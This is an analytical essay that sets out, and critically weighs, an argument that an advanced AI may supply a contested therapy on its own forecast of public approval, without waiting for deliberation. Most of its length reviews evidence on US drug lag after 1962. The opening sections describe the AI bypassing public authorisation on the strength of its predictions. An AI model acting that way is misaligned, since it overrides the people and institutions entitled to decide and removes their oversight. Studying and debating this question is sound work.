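# The Costs of Delay Objection: Drug Lag as a Precedent for Making AI Wait on Public Deliberation

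## The objection and its premises

The costs of delay objection concerns what an advanced artificial intelligence (AI) should do when it can offer people something that their society has not yet judged morally. One view is that the AI should withhold the option until the society has debated it and decided. The objection is that people suffer and die during the wait. Since the 1970s, economists, physicians and regulators in the United States have debated much the same objection to the slow approval of new drugs, and their dispute has produced more data than most of its kind.

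Suppose an AI can supply a therapy for a fatal disease, but some citizens find the therapy morally repugnant, perhaps because of the material it uses or what it changes in the patient. The AI forecasts that the public would accept the therapy after three years of debate. A *predicted verdict* is a forecast of this kind, about what a society would decide if it deliberated. *Deliberation* here means the public process by which a society argues about an option and reaches a binding decision. The AI can supply the therapy today or wait three years for the approval it expects.

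There are two reasons to make AI wait on public deliberation: the decision may be better, and it is the public's to make. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) examines both, though its subject is who should set an AI's norms in general. The decision may be better because people may know better than experts what is good for them, and because a large electorate may find the right answer more reliably than a small one. Steingrüber and Baum are wary of the claim about large electorates, which usually depends on Condorcet's jury theorem. The theorem assumes that there is a right answer to find, that voters judge independently of one another, and that each voter is right more often than wrong.

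Their account of the other reason starts from moral uncertainty. A proof that the therapy is permissible would justify supplying it. But nobody has such a proof and reasonable people disagree, so democrats look for the justification in the consent of the people affected. A decision by those people would have *legitimacy*, which a correct guess by an expert would lack. Legitimacy is the standing a decision has because of who made it and how, apart from whether it is correct. *Position* (2026), a paper on which values AI should follow, draws the same distinction and points out that majorities have endorsed discriminatory norms. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) uses the word in its sociological sense, in which power is legitimate when the public recognises it as justified. But the article's warning that a system's usefulness does not authorise it applies to both senses.

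Waiting for public deliberation can lead to a better decision, and it lets the public make that decision itself. If an AI can accurately predict where the debate would end, it can reach the better decision without waiting. The objector then has to defeat only the second reason for waiting, that the public has not yet made the decision.

That is a large proviso. It is reasonable to ask what a public *would* think after deliberating. In a deliberative poll, a method that the political scientist James Fishkin developed, a random sample of citizens answers a survey, studies balanced materials, discusses them in small groups, questions experts and answers again. According to *DeliberationBench* (2026), average opinion often moves substantially between the two surveys, so a forecaster cannot simply infer the result from today's polls. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud,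 2025) mentions proposals to go further by simulating whole citizens' assemblies and aligning powerful AI with the results.

Jang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, tested such a simulation against a real case. In 2017 a panel of South Koreans deliberated on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors, and 59.2 percent of those who took a side ended in favour. The researchers had six language models each play 498 respondents from the poll's first survey, gave these simulated citizens summaries of both sides' arguments, and had them debate in groups of six. With every model, a majority ended up favouring a halt to construction, and the share for resuming it ranged from 31 to 49 percent. The models were at a disadvantage because they ran with reasoning switched off and had only five facts about each person, and role-play is only one way to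 make a forecast. When asked directly, all six correctly reported the real panel's decision, but from memory. Still, the therapy case assumes a much better forecaster than these, which the objector is entitled to do because the argument is about an AI more advanced than today's.

### The argument in steps

Set out in order, the objection runs as follows.

1. The option would bring large benefits.
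2. Waiting for deliberation postpones these benefits, and people suffer or die meanwhile.
3. A benefit forgone counts as fully as a harm caused.
4. What deliberation adds is worth less than what people lose by the wait.
5. Therefore the AI should act on the predicted verdict.

This objection is a reconstruction from the work of writers who were addressing other questions, mostly in medicine. The objector claims only that an AI need not wait for a public decision it has already predicted, not that benefits justify every action. An AI that acts on such predictions would also withhold a beneficial therapy if it predicted that the public would refuse it.

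The premises also differ in how much the argument depends on them. The first two are matters of fact, and in the therapy case they are true by stipulation. Premise 3 is stronger than necessary. Many people think killing is worse than letting die, but they can give a forgone benefit half or even a tenth of the weight of an inflicted harm and still reach the conclusion if enough people are dying. Most of the disagreement is about premise 4, which assumes that legitimacy and lives can be weighed on the same scale. A defender of waiting may deny this.

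The plainest source for premise 3 is *Deadly Overcaution*, an attack on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) written around 1990 and published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington. *Deadly Overcaution* describes two errors a drug regulator can make: approving a drug that turns out to be dangerous, and rejecting or delaying one that would have helped. It calls them "equally serious in nature" because both lead to unnecessary deaths. This argument rests on consequences alone and does not address the view that an agency is more responsible for the deaths it causes than for those it fails to prevent.

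The psychologist Steven Pinker defended premises 2 and 4 more bluntly in *The moral imperative for bioethics*, a newspaper essay on gene editing in which he told bioethicists to "get out of the way" of biomedical research. He cited an estimate that the world lost 2.5 billion years of healthy life to disease and disability in 2010, and he warned that delaying an effective treatment by even one year could mean death or disability for millions. He rejected the suggestion that prudence requires a pause to think about long-term implications, arguing that nobody can predict technology more than a few years ahead, so policies based on longer-range predictions will probably do more harm than good.

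This answer fits the therapy case awkwardly. Pinker plays down deliberation because a technology's effects are hard to predict, whereas the objector plays it down because the AI can predict the public's view of the technology very well. A reader who accepts Pinker's pessimism about the first kind of forecast may also doubt the second. Pinker's list of treatments that people once decried and now take for granted, among them vaccination, anaesthesia, organ transplants and in-vitro fertilisation, helps the objector more. It shows that moral repugnance at a therapy can fade, but not how often it does, because Pinker was collecting cases where it had faded.

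The nearest statement about AI itself is by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Bostrom compares rapid development to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, rather than to Russian roulette, as its opponents often do. He points out that 170,000 people die every day in a world without superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). He then models how long it is worth waiting for AI to become safer. The benefit of waiting in his model is a lower chance of catastrophe, and the model does not include public authorisation. He also states that the analysis does not by itself imply any particular policy. Bostrom therefore supports something like premises 1 and 2 but does not address premise 4.

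### Three different delays

Bostrom's figure also shows how easily one delay passes for another. "Delaying AI" can mean at least three things.

A government or a laboratory may delay *building* an advanced system. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models this as a pause in which a laboratory stops adding capability and does safety research instead. The pause removes the danger of taking new steps but leaves the danger from existing systems. Let *w* be that remaining danger per month, *m* the rate at which research reduces it, and *δ* the length of the pause in months. The pause then adds *w*(1 − e^(−*mδ*))/*m* of exposure, which has to be weighed against the protection that the research gives to later development. If the research achieves nothing, the added exposure is *δw* and the laboratory gains nothing by waiting. The model treats this exposure as the harm of waiting and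 does not include patients who miss a therapy.

A developer may also delay releasing a system it has already built. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) deals with open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Its formula for the welfare that results from withholding a model subtracts a fixed amount for each year of delay and the harm that accumulates before release. Bostrom's model covers both kinds of delay, separating the time until a sufficiently general AI becomes deployable from any further pause that people choose before rolling it out.

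In the third case, the AI is already at work but delays *using one of the many options* it could offer. The costs of delay objection concerns this kind of delay, while most published estimates concern the first two.

The difference matters a great deal for premise 2. The 170,000 daily deaths are from all causes worldwide. They have some bearing on a delay in building or releasing a system that might cure nearly everything, but very little on three years of argument about one therapy for one disease, during which the same AI can go on supplying every treatment that nobody finds repugnant. An objector who applies the worldwide figure to a delay of this last kind overstates the harm, perhaps by orders of magnitude. The exception is a contested treatment with very general effects, such as one that stops ageing, where the third delay could do nearly as much harm as the second.

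The two kinds of delay also have different benefits. A pause in building or releasing an AI gives engineers time to make it safer, so defenders of the pause can argue that it saves lives too. When the AI holds back a therapy it knows to be safe, the delay may not save anyone, so its defenders have to argue from the quality of the decision and from who should make it.

### Drug approval as the precedent

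In economics, the *opportunity cost* of a choice is what one gives up by not taking the best alternative. The *cost of delay* is an opportunity cost, namely the benefits people lose because an option reaches them later than it could have. No one is billed for these losses, so critics of drug regulation have worked hard to estimate them. The table shows where the cost of delay arises for an *approval agency*, a public body such as the FDA whose permission a company needs to sell a product.

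| | The product does more good than harm | The product does more harm than good |
|---|---|---|
| **The agency lets it through** | Correct: patients benefit | *Wrongful approval* (Type I error): the product injures people |
| **The agency holds it back** | *Wrongful delay* (Type II error): people suffer or die for want of it | Correct: the agency spares people the injury |

Thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in the countries where it was sold, belongs in the bottom right cell for the United States because an FDA reviewer withheld approval there. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's example for the bottom left cell is misoprostol, which prevents the stomach ulcers that aspirin and similar painkillers cause. The FDA estimated that such ulcers killed 10,000 to 20,000 people a year. Assuming the drug was 94 percent effective, the Institute calculated that approving it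 without the nine and a half months of FDA review might have saved 8,000 to 15,000 lives.

This calculation is inexact, as the Institute concedes. It is correct only if the drug reduces deaths by as much as it reduces ulcers and reaches everyone at risk. More important, it counts the whole review period as a loss caused by the FDA, as if the agency had known on the first day what it knew on the last. Once a drug is approved, its review always looks like wrongful delay. The objection is stronger in the therapy case, where the AI is assumed to have the answer on the first day.

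When the table is applied to AI, its columns instead show whether the public, after deliberating, would accept or refuse the option. Wrongful approval becomes using an option the public would have refused, and wrongful delay becomes withholding one it would have accepted. The table has no separate cell for legitimacy. If an AI supplies an acceptable therapy before anyone has authorised it, the case falls in the top left cell, which is marked correct, but the two sides disagree about exactly that classification.

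Drug approval is nonetheless the natural precedent. Critics have for decades accused the FDA of causing deaths by making people wait for new drugs, and the record is long enough to check the accusation. Researchers can compare the periods before and after a 1962 law that required companies to prove new drugs effective as well as safe. They can also compare the United States with Britain, which had similar medical standards but different rules.

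The obvious weakness of the precedent is that drug agencies review evidence, whereas public deliberation settles values. An application to the FDA may contain more than 100,000 pages of clinical data, and the agency can in principle learn from more data whether a drug works, but no trial can establish whether a therapy is repugnant. Drug review does involve some value judgments, because how much risk to accept for a given benefit is partly a question of values, as the Institute insists when it argues for leaving the choice to patients and their doctors. Even so, the drug record is far more useful for assessing premises 1 and 2 than premise 4.

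Sometimes a single drug raises both kinds of question. The Institute's article mentioned RU-486, the French abortion pill, which had also shown promise against tumours of the brain and spine. It predicted that the abortion debate would slow the FDA's review and that political opposition would block the drug's other uses. Patients with such tumours would then be waiting because of a moral dispute over a different use of the drug, which is closer to the therapy case than anything in the dispute over ulcer drugs.

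## The drug lag: what was measured after 1962

Thalidomide went on sale in Europe and Australia as a sedative, and doctors also prescribed it for morning sickness. Women who took it during pregnancy gave birth to more than 10,000 babies with severe deformities, in the worst cases with hands and feet growing directly from the shoulders and hips. In the United States, the William S. Merrell Company's application to sell the drug went to Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer. The 1938 law then in force required a company to show that a drug was safe, but let it start selling unless the FDA objected within sixty days.

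Kelsey found that Merrell's application consisted mostly of anecdotes and testimonials from doctors the company paid, so she declared it incomplete and asked for more evidence. She never formally refused it, and was still waiting for satisfactory evidence when reports of the deformities arrived from Germany and Australia and Merrell withdrew it. In August 1962 President Kennedy gave her a medal.

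The United States did not escape thalidomide entirely, because the 1938 law left experimental use almost unsupervised. Seidman's *The Politics of Policy Analysis* (1977) reports that some 1,200 American doctors received 2.5 million "experimental" tablets. About 20,000 patients took the drug, 624 of them reportedly pregnant, and ten babies were born deformed as a result. The doctors had no legal duty to tell these patients that the drug was experimental.

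Senator Estes Kefauver had been attacking the drug industry since 1959 over high prices and dubious new products, with little success. The thalidomide disaster gave him the majority he needed to pass the Kefauver-Harris amendments in 1962. The amendments required companies to prove effectiveness through "adequate and well-controlled investigations". They also removed the deadline for the FDA's decision and required companies to submit their plans for human trials in advance and, with some exceptions, to obtain the subjects' consent. Paperwork grew as a result. Seidman reports that Parke-Davis submitted 27 pages for a preparation it marketed in 1938 and about 72,000 for an anaesthetic in 1968.

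### Would the new law have stopped thalidomide?

Critics of the 1962 amendments have long said that requiring proof of effectiveness would not have stopped thalidomide. In *Two Thalidomide Disasters*, a polemic against the FDA, Hooper and Henderson (2024) call the law the second disaster. They argue that thalidomide did calm people, so it would have passed a test of effectiveness, and that the FDA already had the power to reject an unsafe drug. They also quote two drug researchers, William Kennedy and Lionel Edwards, who think that even the post-1962 safety tests would have missed the danger. The strain of rodent that reveals the defect was not in common use, and a trial of ordinary size might have included too few affected births.

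Later animal experiments give this some support. Gieringer (1985), in *The Safety and Efficacy of New Drug Approval*, reports that 13 of 22 failed to show thalidomide's effects, including experiments on the most commonly used species. But the other nine did show them, so an agency that required tests in several species would have had a fair chance of finding the defect.

Hooper and Henderson are right about effectiveness, but they leave out the rest of the law. The ten American babies were victims of uncontrolled experimental use, which the amendments did address. The amendments also removed the deadline. Kelsey had held the drug back by repeatedly finding the application incomplete, and after 1962 an examiner with doubts no longer needed to do that. Hooper and Henderson also offer a less heroic account of her delay, in which she had mislaid part of the file and kept asking questions to hide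 the loss. This account relies on the memory of one former colleague, and it doesn't explain away the gaps she identified in the evidence.

On either account, the experience of women abroad revealed the danger. Gieringer estimates that approval would have caused between 10,000 and 19,000 casualties in the United States, but adds that if other countries had been as cautious as the FDA, Americans might have been the ones to discover the danger. The American delay was so beneficial because other countries had approved the drug earlier.

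### Wardell's comparison with Britain

A *drug lag* is how much later a useful drug reaches patients in one country than in another, or than it would under lighter regulation. In the early 1970s, William Wardell, a pharmacologist at the University of Rochester, set out to measure it by comparing the United States with Britain, where the rules were looser. In 1963, a British committee began reviewing the safety of new drugs before they were sold, but companies did not have to formally prove effectiveness until 1971.

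Wardell sorted the drugs introduced between 1962 and 1971 by whether they were available only in the United States, only in Britain or in both. The United States lagged well behind Britain. To see whether the missing drugs were worth having, he reviewed the medical evidence on most of them and generally concluded that Americans should have had them. He also surveyed doctors. The British doctors considered the drugs important. Most of the Americans had not heard of them, but those who had usually wanted them. Doctors may, however, rate a drug highly because they are used to it. Wardell found that Britain had suffered somewhat more from adverse reactions, but judged that it had gained more from having effective drugs sooner.

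The lag varied a good deal by type of drug. Wardell found it much longer for heart and circulatory drugs than for antibiotics, and Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (1978), suggest this was because an antibiotic's effectiveness is easier to prove. The FDA approved propranolol, the first of the heart drugs called beta blockers to reach American patients, in 1968, three years after Britain did. For drugs in general, the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, later found that four out of five foreign countries completed their reviews 6 to 18 months faster than the FDA.

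The law was only one cause of the lag. The FDA approved no new cardiovascular drugs between 1968 and 1972, and some of its staff told Seidman that one official who could block such drugs had thought there were already enough on the market. The lag might have been shorter under the same law with a different official.

The FDA at first denied there was a problem. The director of its Bureau of Drugs testified at Senate hearings in 1973 that Americans were not deprived of any significant drug whose safety and effectiveness had been adequately substantiated. Seidman points out that this was nearly a tautology, since the FDA decided what counted as adequate. The bureau's next director appeared beside Wardell at another hearing the following year and retracted the earlier statements, while Wardell acknowledged that the agency had improved. The existence of a lag in the late 1960s and early 1970s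 is the least disputed finding in this literature.

### Practolol

Practolol, a beta blocker that British doctors could prescribe and American doctors could not, is the best-known example of the lag and also the most awkward. Writers on the drug lag commonly credit Wardell with an estimate that it could have saved 10,000 American lives a year. At the 1973 hearings, Senator Gaylord Nelson demanded that the economist Sam Peltzman name one important drug that Americans lacked, and practolol was one of two that Peltzman had mentioned. The choice was reasonable at the time because propranolol was unsuitable for many patients with asthma or heart failure, some of whom could take practolol.

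Practolol turned out to damage the eyes, skin and abdominal lining of some patients, and its manufacturer withdrew it from general use in Britain in the mid-1970s. Gieringer lists about 1,000 British casualties, some 100 of them severe. Doctors recognised the side effects only after 250,000 patient-years of use, far more than any trial before marketing could supply, so a strict review might well have passed the drug. The FDA never reviewed it, because nobody applied. As with thalidomide, the delay spared Americans because the harm emerged first in patients abroad.

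Practolol no longer works as an example of a drug that the FDA should have approved sooner, but a figure close to Wardell's has better support for another beta blocker, timolol. In November 1981 the FDA approved timolol for preventing second heart attacks and estimated that it could save 6,500 to 10,000 lives a year. Gieringer applies this rate to the seven months between the publication of the decisive trial and the approval, and gets roughly 4,000 to 5,800 preventable deaths. Wardell had argued that good evidence for this use of beta blockers existed as early as 1974, and on that basis Gieringer raises the total to between 45,000 and 70,000.

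The larger figure is doubtful because it relies on the early evidence as if it were as good as the later trial. American doctors could also already prescribe propranolol for the purpose, although they were reluctant to use a drug in a way the FDA had not approved. Still, beta blockers as a class did save lives, and American patients got the benefit late. The mistake was to rest the case on a single drug before anyone knew its full effects, since an estimate of lives lost to delay depends on how well the drug's harms are known at the time.

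### Peltzman's forecast

Wardell looked at particular drugs. Peltzman, then at the University of California, Los Angeles, wanted to estimate the whole law's effect, including the drugs that nobody developed because of it. *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) counted *new chemical entities*, which are drugs whose active ingredient has not been marketed before. This category excludes new combinations and new brands of old drugs but includes nearly all the important advances.

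He began by forecasting how many there would have been without the amendments. He supposed that drug companies want a stock of formulas in proportion to the market they expect, and that each year they close part of the gap between the stock they want and the stock they have. His equation was

*n* = *a* + *bX* + *cP* − *kN*

where *n* is the number of new chemical entities introduced in a year, *X* measures prescriptions sold about two years earlier, *P* measures spending on doctors at that time, and *N* is the number of entities already introduced. The remaining letters are constants. He estimated them from the years 1948 to 1962, and *k* came out at 0.67, which means that companies closed about two-thirds of the gap each year.

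The equation fitted the earlier period well, including a slump from 63 new entities in 1959 to 27 just before the amendments passed. This matters because the FDA's first defence was that the decline had begun before the law. Peltzman then applied the equation to the actual sales and spending figures for the years after 1962. It predicted 41 new entities a year, about the same as before, but companies introduced 16. He attributed the whole difference of 25 to the amendments.

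Peltzman checked his forecast against Wardell's British figures. The United States had introduced 1.13 times as many new entities as Britain in 1960–61 but only 0.52 times as many in 1966–71, a fall of more than half relative to Britain. His forecast implied a fall of about two-thirds for the later years. He thought the British comparison understated the effect of the American rules, because British companies also sold in America and would have dropped some drugs because of those rules.

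### From missing drugs to a tax

Kefauver had complained that companies marketed trivial variants of old drugs with exaggerated claims, that busy doctors believed the claims, and that patients overpaid. If the amendments had kept only such products off the market, patients would have gained from having fewer new drugs. Peltzman therefore needed to know what the missing drugs would have been worth.

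He used *consumer surplus*, the difference between what buyers would have been willing to pay for something and what they did pay. When demand falls in a straight line as the price rises, the surplus is a triangle, equal to half the quantity sold multiplied by the gap between the actual price and the price at which nobody would buy. Peltzman estimated such a line from the prices and market shares of new drugs. Just before the amendments, new entities cost about 1.20 times as much as older drugs of the same type, and by his estimate sales would have ceased at 1.87 times. Their share of prescriptions in the categories they entered was about 12.6 percent by the average he used, and those categories were worth about $1.22 billion a year at the size of the 1970 market. So the annual surplus from one year's new drugs was

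½ × (1.87 − 1.20) × 0.126 × $1.22 billion ≈ $52 million.

The same calculation for the drugs introduced after the amendments gives about $10 million, so the loss was $42 million a year for each year's new drugs. Since a drug goes on being useful, Peltzman assumed this annual loss would continue forever, discounted it at 10 percent, and got a total of $420 million.

The slope of the demand line is the least reliable part of this estimate. When Peltzman estimated the effect of price on quantity, buyers seemed rather insensitive to price, which makes the surplus large. When he reversed the regression, they seemed about ten times more sensitive, which makes the surplus small. He used the midpoint and warned that his results indicated only orders of magnitude.

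Peltzman next subtracted the money that the amendments saved on useless drugs. He reasoned that if exaggerated claims had fooled doctors before 1962, experience should have taught them better, and demand for the drugs should have fallen after a few years. Demand hardly fell. New entities introduced in 1960–62 held 8.3 percent of their markets both one year and four years after introduction, while their relative price slipped slightly. Peltzman attributed all of the small decline beyond that seen among later drugs to disappointed expectations. He put the resulting waste in the first year at $0.4 million, against a surplus of $43 million.

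This assumes that doctors learn from experience whether a drug works, which was exactly what supporters of the law doubted. Peltzman accordingly looked for buyers and judges who should have known better:

- Hospitals, whose specialist committees often choose drugs, were at first much slower than other buyers to take up the drugs of 1960–62. Within four years they had caught up, so they seemed to have been cautious rather than better informed.
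- Illinois and California kept lists of drugs that their public assistance programmes would pay for. Drugs from before the amendments were no less likely to appear on the lists than later ones, and in California they were more likely to.
- The American Medical Association published evaluations of individual drugs. On Peltzman's deliberately harsh reading, 16 of 80 drugs from 1960–62 were either ineffective or no better than a cheaper alternative, compared with 9 of 94 from 1964–70.

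The last comparison is the only one that favours the law. The proportion of poor drugs fell by half, though with so few drugs the difference narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance. Peltzman replied that spending on poor drugs offset about a third of the surplus from new drugs both before and after 1962, so the law had reduced waste only by reducing new drugs overall, good and bad. He concluded that an arbitrary quota on new drugs would have produced much the same data.

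In his final estimate, consumers lost $300 million to $400 million a year in surplus, and another $50 million because older drugs faced less competition and cost more. On the most generous assumptions, they saved $100 million to $150 million on ineffective drugs, but he thought this figure should be cut by more than half because demand for such drugs faded anyway. The net loss was equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on the $5 billion that Americans spent on drugs each year.

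The tax Peltzman estimated is a sum of money, though critics often cite his study in arguments about deaths. He acknowledged that his method was unsuited to unusually harmful or unusually beneficial drugs, which matter most for lives. He treated them separately in a longer study and reached a similar verdict, but Seidman describes that part as highly speculative, since nobody knew how many disasters or breakthroughs to expect under either regime. The 1973 figures bear on the first premise of the costs of delay objection, that the benefits are large, but they are of little use for estimating how many people died.

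### The replies to Peltzman

Senator Nelson's subcommittee held its hearings partly to discredit Peltzman's results, and the questioning was hostile, but one objection challenged the basis of his method. Nelson denied that sales could measure medical value, citing a drug that doctors prescribed often although most experts thought they should hardly use it. Peltzman replied that he was claiming the converse, that if a drug is a real advance, somebody ought to be buying it. That is a fair reply for good drugs, but his estimate of waste also depended on buyers abandoning bad ones. Gieringer, a critic of the FDA, agreed with Nelson on this point and noted that worthless and even harmful patent medicines had often sold very well.

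Economists also challenged the economic method of Peltzman's study. Gieringer's list of these challenges includes *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (McGuire, Nelson and Spavins, 1975), a comment published in the same journal and under the same title as the study.

The FDA objected to Peltzman's count, arguing that the number of truly important new drugs had been stable for 22 years and that only marginal ones had disappeared. Peltzman responded that the FDA's criteria for importance were subjective and that an unpublished version of its own list showed a significant change. Grabowski and colleagues found that most academic lists of important drugs also showed a decline. New drugs' share of sales also fell more than it should have if only marginal drugs had disappeared. New entities introduced in 1957–61 accounted for 20 percent of drug sales at the end of that period, while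 those introduced in 1967–71 accounted for only 5.5 percent.

The most damaging criticism was that Peltzman attributed to the law everything his model of market demand could not explain, although several other things changed at about the same time. Researchers may have used up the easier discoveries of the 1940s and 1950s, which would explain why fewer new drugs were also appearing in Britain, France and Germany. Advances in toxicology made safety tests more elaborate, and companies had their own reasons to adopt them. Thalidomide had also frightened people. The economist Stanley Lebergott told the Senate that the number of adventurous drugs would have fallen even if the FDA had done nothing.

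### Britain as a control

Grabowski and colleagues tried to separate these causes. In an earlier study by the economist Martin Baily, both the law and the exhaustion of research opportunities had seemed to matter. When Grabowski and colleagues added five more years of data, Baily's measure of exhaustion was no longer statistically significant, which suggested that American data alone could not separate the causes.

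They turned to Britain for the same reason as Wardell. Exhausted opportunities, better toxicology and fear of another thalidomide should have affected British companies about as much as American ones, but the 1962 amendments applied only in the United States. For each country they calculated the number of new entities discovered and introduced there per million dollars of research spending, at constant prices, allowing five years for the spending to produce results. The table gives their figures.

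| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 0.232 | 0.408 |
| 1962–66 | 0.054 | 0.232 |
| 1966–70 | 0.039 | 0.144 |

Between the first and last rows, productivity fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. Some factor was therefore making drug research less productive in both countries, and an additional factor was reducing productivity further in the United States. Dividing the American decline by the British one suggests that this additional factor roughly doubled the cost of a new drug.

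The researchers refined this calculation with regressions. They assumed that without the amendments American productivity would have declined after 1960 at the British rate, about 15 percent a year, and estimated how much further it dropped once the law changed. They found that the amendments multiplied the average cost of a new entity by between 1.8 and 2.3, depending on the specification. They chose their assumptions to keep this figure low. In particular, they attributed none of the British decline to regulation, although Britain had tightened its own rules in 1963 and British companies had to meet FDA requirements to sell in the United States.

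The comparison is limited because the researchers had British productivity figures for only two years before the law, and the countries may have differed in ways they did not measure. Even so, it is a much better test than Peltzman's. It contradicts his claim that the law caused the *whole* decline, but it still shows that the law had a large effect of its own, accounting for more than a third of the increase in the cost of a new drug over the decade. A later study by Steven Wiggins, which Gieringer cites, used only data from the 1970s and estimated that regulation reduced the number of new drugs by 60 percent, so the true effect may be well above the cautious estimate.

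Advocates have not always taken the correction into account. Half a century later, Hooper and Henderson still cite Peltzman's 61 percent shortfall and infer that Americans may have 60 percent fewer good new drugs than they should. Grabowski and colleagues' comparison does not support applying the figure to the present in this way.

### Counting lives

Gieringer wanted an estimate in lives rather than dollars. He was a policy consultant at Stanford who favoured replacing compulsory approval with warnings on labels, and he published in the journal of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank. He selected diseases for which new drugs had clearly helped between 1950 and 1977, mainly high blood pressure and stroke, and asked medical experts how much of the fall in death rates was due to drugs. He estimated that by the end of the period drugs were preventing between 50 and 102 deaths a year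 per 100,000 people.

If every new drug had arrived a year later, the country would have been one year behind in a steadily growing benefit. Averaged over 27 years, that benefit grew each year by about 1.9 to 3.8 deaths prevented per 100,000 people, or 3,700 to 7,600 lives in a population of 200 million. A one-year lag would therefore mean 37,000 to 76,000 lives lost per decade, or slightly fewer without tuberculosis, for which the main breakthrough came before 1950. When Gieringer wrote, approval times for important drugs averaged between 8 and 19 months, and he scaled the result to those times to get his range of 21,000 to 120,000 lives per decade.

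On the other side, he listed the drug accidents from 1950 to 1980 that had killed or disabled at least 100 people anywhere in the world. Three disasters dominated the list: thalidomide, an over-concentrated asthma inhaler that killed about 3,500 children, and an anti-diarrhoea drug that crippled or blinded thousands in Japan. He estimated from the difference between American and foreign casualty rates that the FDA's strictness prevented about 5,000 deaths and injuries per decade, or 10,000 in the worst case.

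By these figures, wrongful delay killed at least twice as many people as wrongful approval would have harmed, and perhaps more than twenty times as many. He can be criticized for counting the FDA's entire review time as delay, since foreign agencies also take time. But using the General Accounting Office's gap of 6 to 18 months instead changes the range little, to roughly 16,000 to 114,000.

Gieringer's calculation has more serious problems. He called the experts' answers "best guess" estimates, and he could not observe what a delay would have done. Most of the drugs behind the fall in deaths were approved before 1962, when reviews were short, so the calculation shows how many deaths a lag could cause, not how many the amendments did cause. His list of accidents also leaves out dangerous drugs that companies abandoned because the required tests exposed them. There may have been many of these.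 Grabowski and colleagues report that about one in three drugs entering human trials in the 1950s reached the market, and fewer than one in ten by the 1970s, though some of the abandoned drugs were no doubt good ones. Gieringer also left out non-fatal illness and every drug that regulation had prevented from being developed, and these omissions understate the harm of regulation.

The total depends most on the assumption that a year's delay in approval delays the benefits by a year, and Gieringer's own largest example is evidence against it. Drugs for high blood pressure were on sale for more than a decade before a public education campaign in the early 1970s persuaded large numbers of people to take them. Much of the delay in benefits therefore came after approval, although Gieringer suspects that the FDA's limits on what companies could say about the drugs lengthened it.

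## The invisible graveyard: why an agency might delay too much

If slow approval causes anything like as many deaths as Gieringer estimated, the FDA's doctors and scientists, whose job is to protect public health, must have some reason for not hurrying. Critics of the agency think the reason is how people assign blame. If the FDA approves a dangerous drug, reporters can name the victims, and the officials who signed the approval can be blamed, but when a good drug arrives late, nobody can tell which of the dead it would have saved. Officials who want to avoid blame will therefore keep asking for data even after the delay has begun to cause more deaths than it prevents.

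### The argument from blame

Sam Kazman made this argument in *Deadly Overcaution*, an attack on the FDA published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute. His strongest evidence comes from Alexander Schmidt, a former FDA commissioner, who could not find one case in the agency's history of a congressional committee investigating a failure to approve a drug. Schmidt said that hearings criticising approvals were too frequent to count, and he thought the message to his staff was clear.

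In *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, the economists Daniel Klein and Alexander Tabarrok imagine a boy called Tommy. If a drug's side effects make Tommy ill, television reporters film him in hospital and viewers want to know who approved it. If he dies of a disease that an unapproved drug would have cured, his parents will probably never hear of the drug. Klein and Tabarrok add that wrongful approvals tend to correct themselves, because injuries lead to complaints, lawsuits and medical reviews. Wrongful delay prompts none of these, so an agency can repeat the mistake for years. In *A Deadly Caution* (2015), an article for the free-market Foundation for Economic Education (FEE), Tabarrok wrote that the victims of delay lie in an "invisible graveyard". Critics of the FDA now use the phrase for all the unidentifiable people who die because a good product came late or never.

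Rewards may favor delay as much as punishments do. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Drug Approvals and Deadly Delays* quotes a commentator who thought Kelsey's colleagues learned from her medal for holding back thalidomide that they would get no credit for speed.

The most direct testimony about motives comes from Henry Miller, a physician at the FDA from 1979 to 1994, whom Klein and Tabarrok quote. In the early 1980s his team was ready to recommend approval of genetically engineered human insulin after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. According to Miller, his supervisor agreed that the evidence was compelling but refused to sign. If anything went wrong, the supervisor told him, "think how bad it will look that we approved the drug so quickly."

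Miller is a committed critic remembering a private conversation, but his story is believable and fits what Schmidt said. Still, it doesn't show that the agency is too cautious. Officials who fear blame will be more cautious than they would otherwise be, but that is excessive only if they would otherwise have been about right. If other pressures were making them lax, the fear might bring them closer to the level of caution that saves the most lives.

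### A worked case: streptokinase

To show what the fear costs, Kazman estimated the deaths during the review of two drugs. One was misoprostol, the ulcer drug, and the other was streptokinase, which dissolves the clots that cause heart attacks. American hospitals admitted about 700,000 heart attack patients a year, and 9 percent of them died there. Studies had shown that the drug cut these deaths by 18 percent, so it could save

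700,000 × 0.09 × 0.18 ≈ 11,000 lives a year.

In November 1987 the FDA approved the drug for injection into a vein, two years after receiving the application. Kazman concluded that 22,000 people might have died because of the review.

As with misoprostol, the estimate assumes that every patient would have received the drug, but doctors avoid giving clot-dissolving drugs to patients who are prone to bleeding. Doctors also take time to adopt a new treatment. Kazman fairly replies that approval two years earlier would have brought the whole process of adoption forward by two years. But then the loss depends on how many patients eventually got the drug, which would be well below 700,000 a year.

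Kazman again counts the whole review as avoidable. It is more defensible to count from May 1987, when the FDA's own advisory committee recommended approval. The agency took another six months, which at Kazman's rate means about 5,500 deaths. Even if only half the patients would have received the drug, the number is large, and it is hard to see what the FDA learned in those months that justified the delay.

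At the same meeting the committee voted against TPA, a newer clot-dissolving drug, because it wanted proof that patients lived longer and was worried about strokes. The *Wall Street Journal* ran a series of critical articles, and an editorial in *Science* warned of blood on the regulator's hands. The FDA approved TPA soon after streptokinase. So officials did sometimes get bad publicity during a delay. The publicity may have been undeserved in this case, since Kazman's own notes mention a later study that cast doubt on TPA's superiority to streptokinase.

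### Identified and statistical victims

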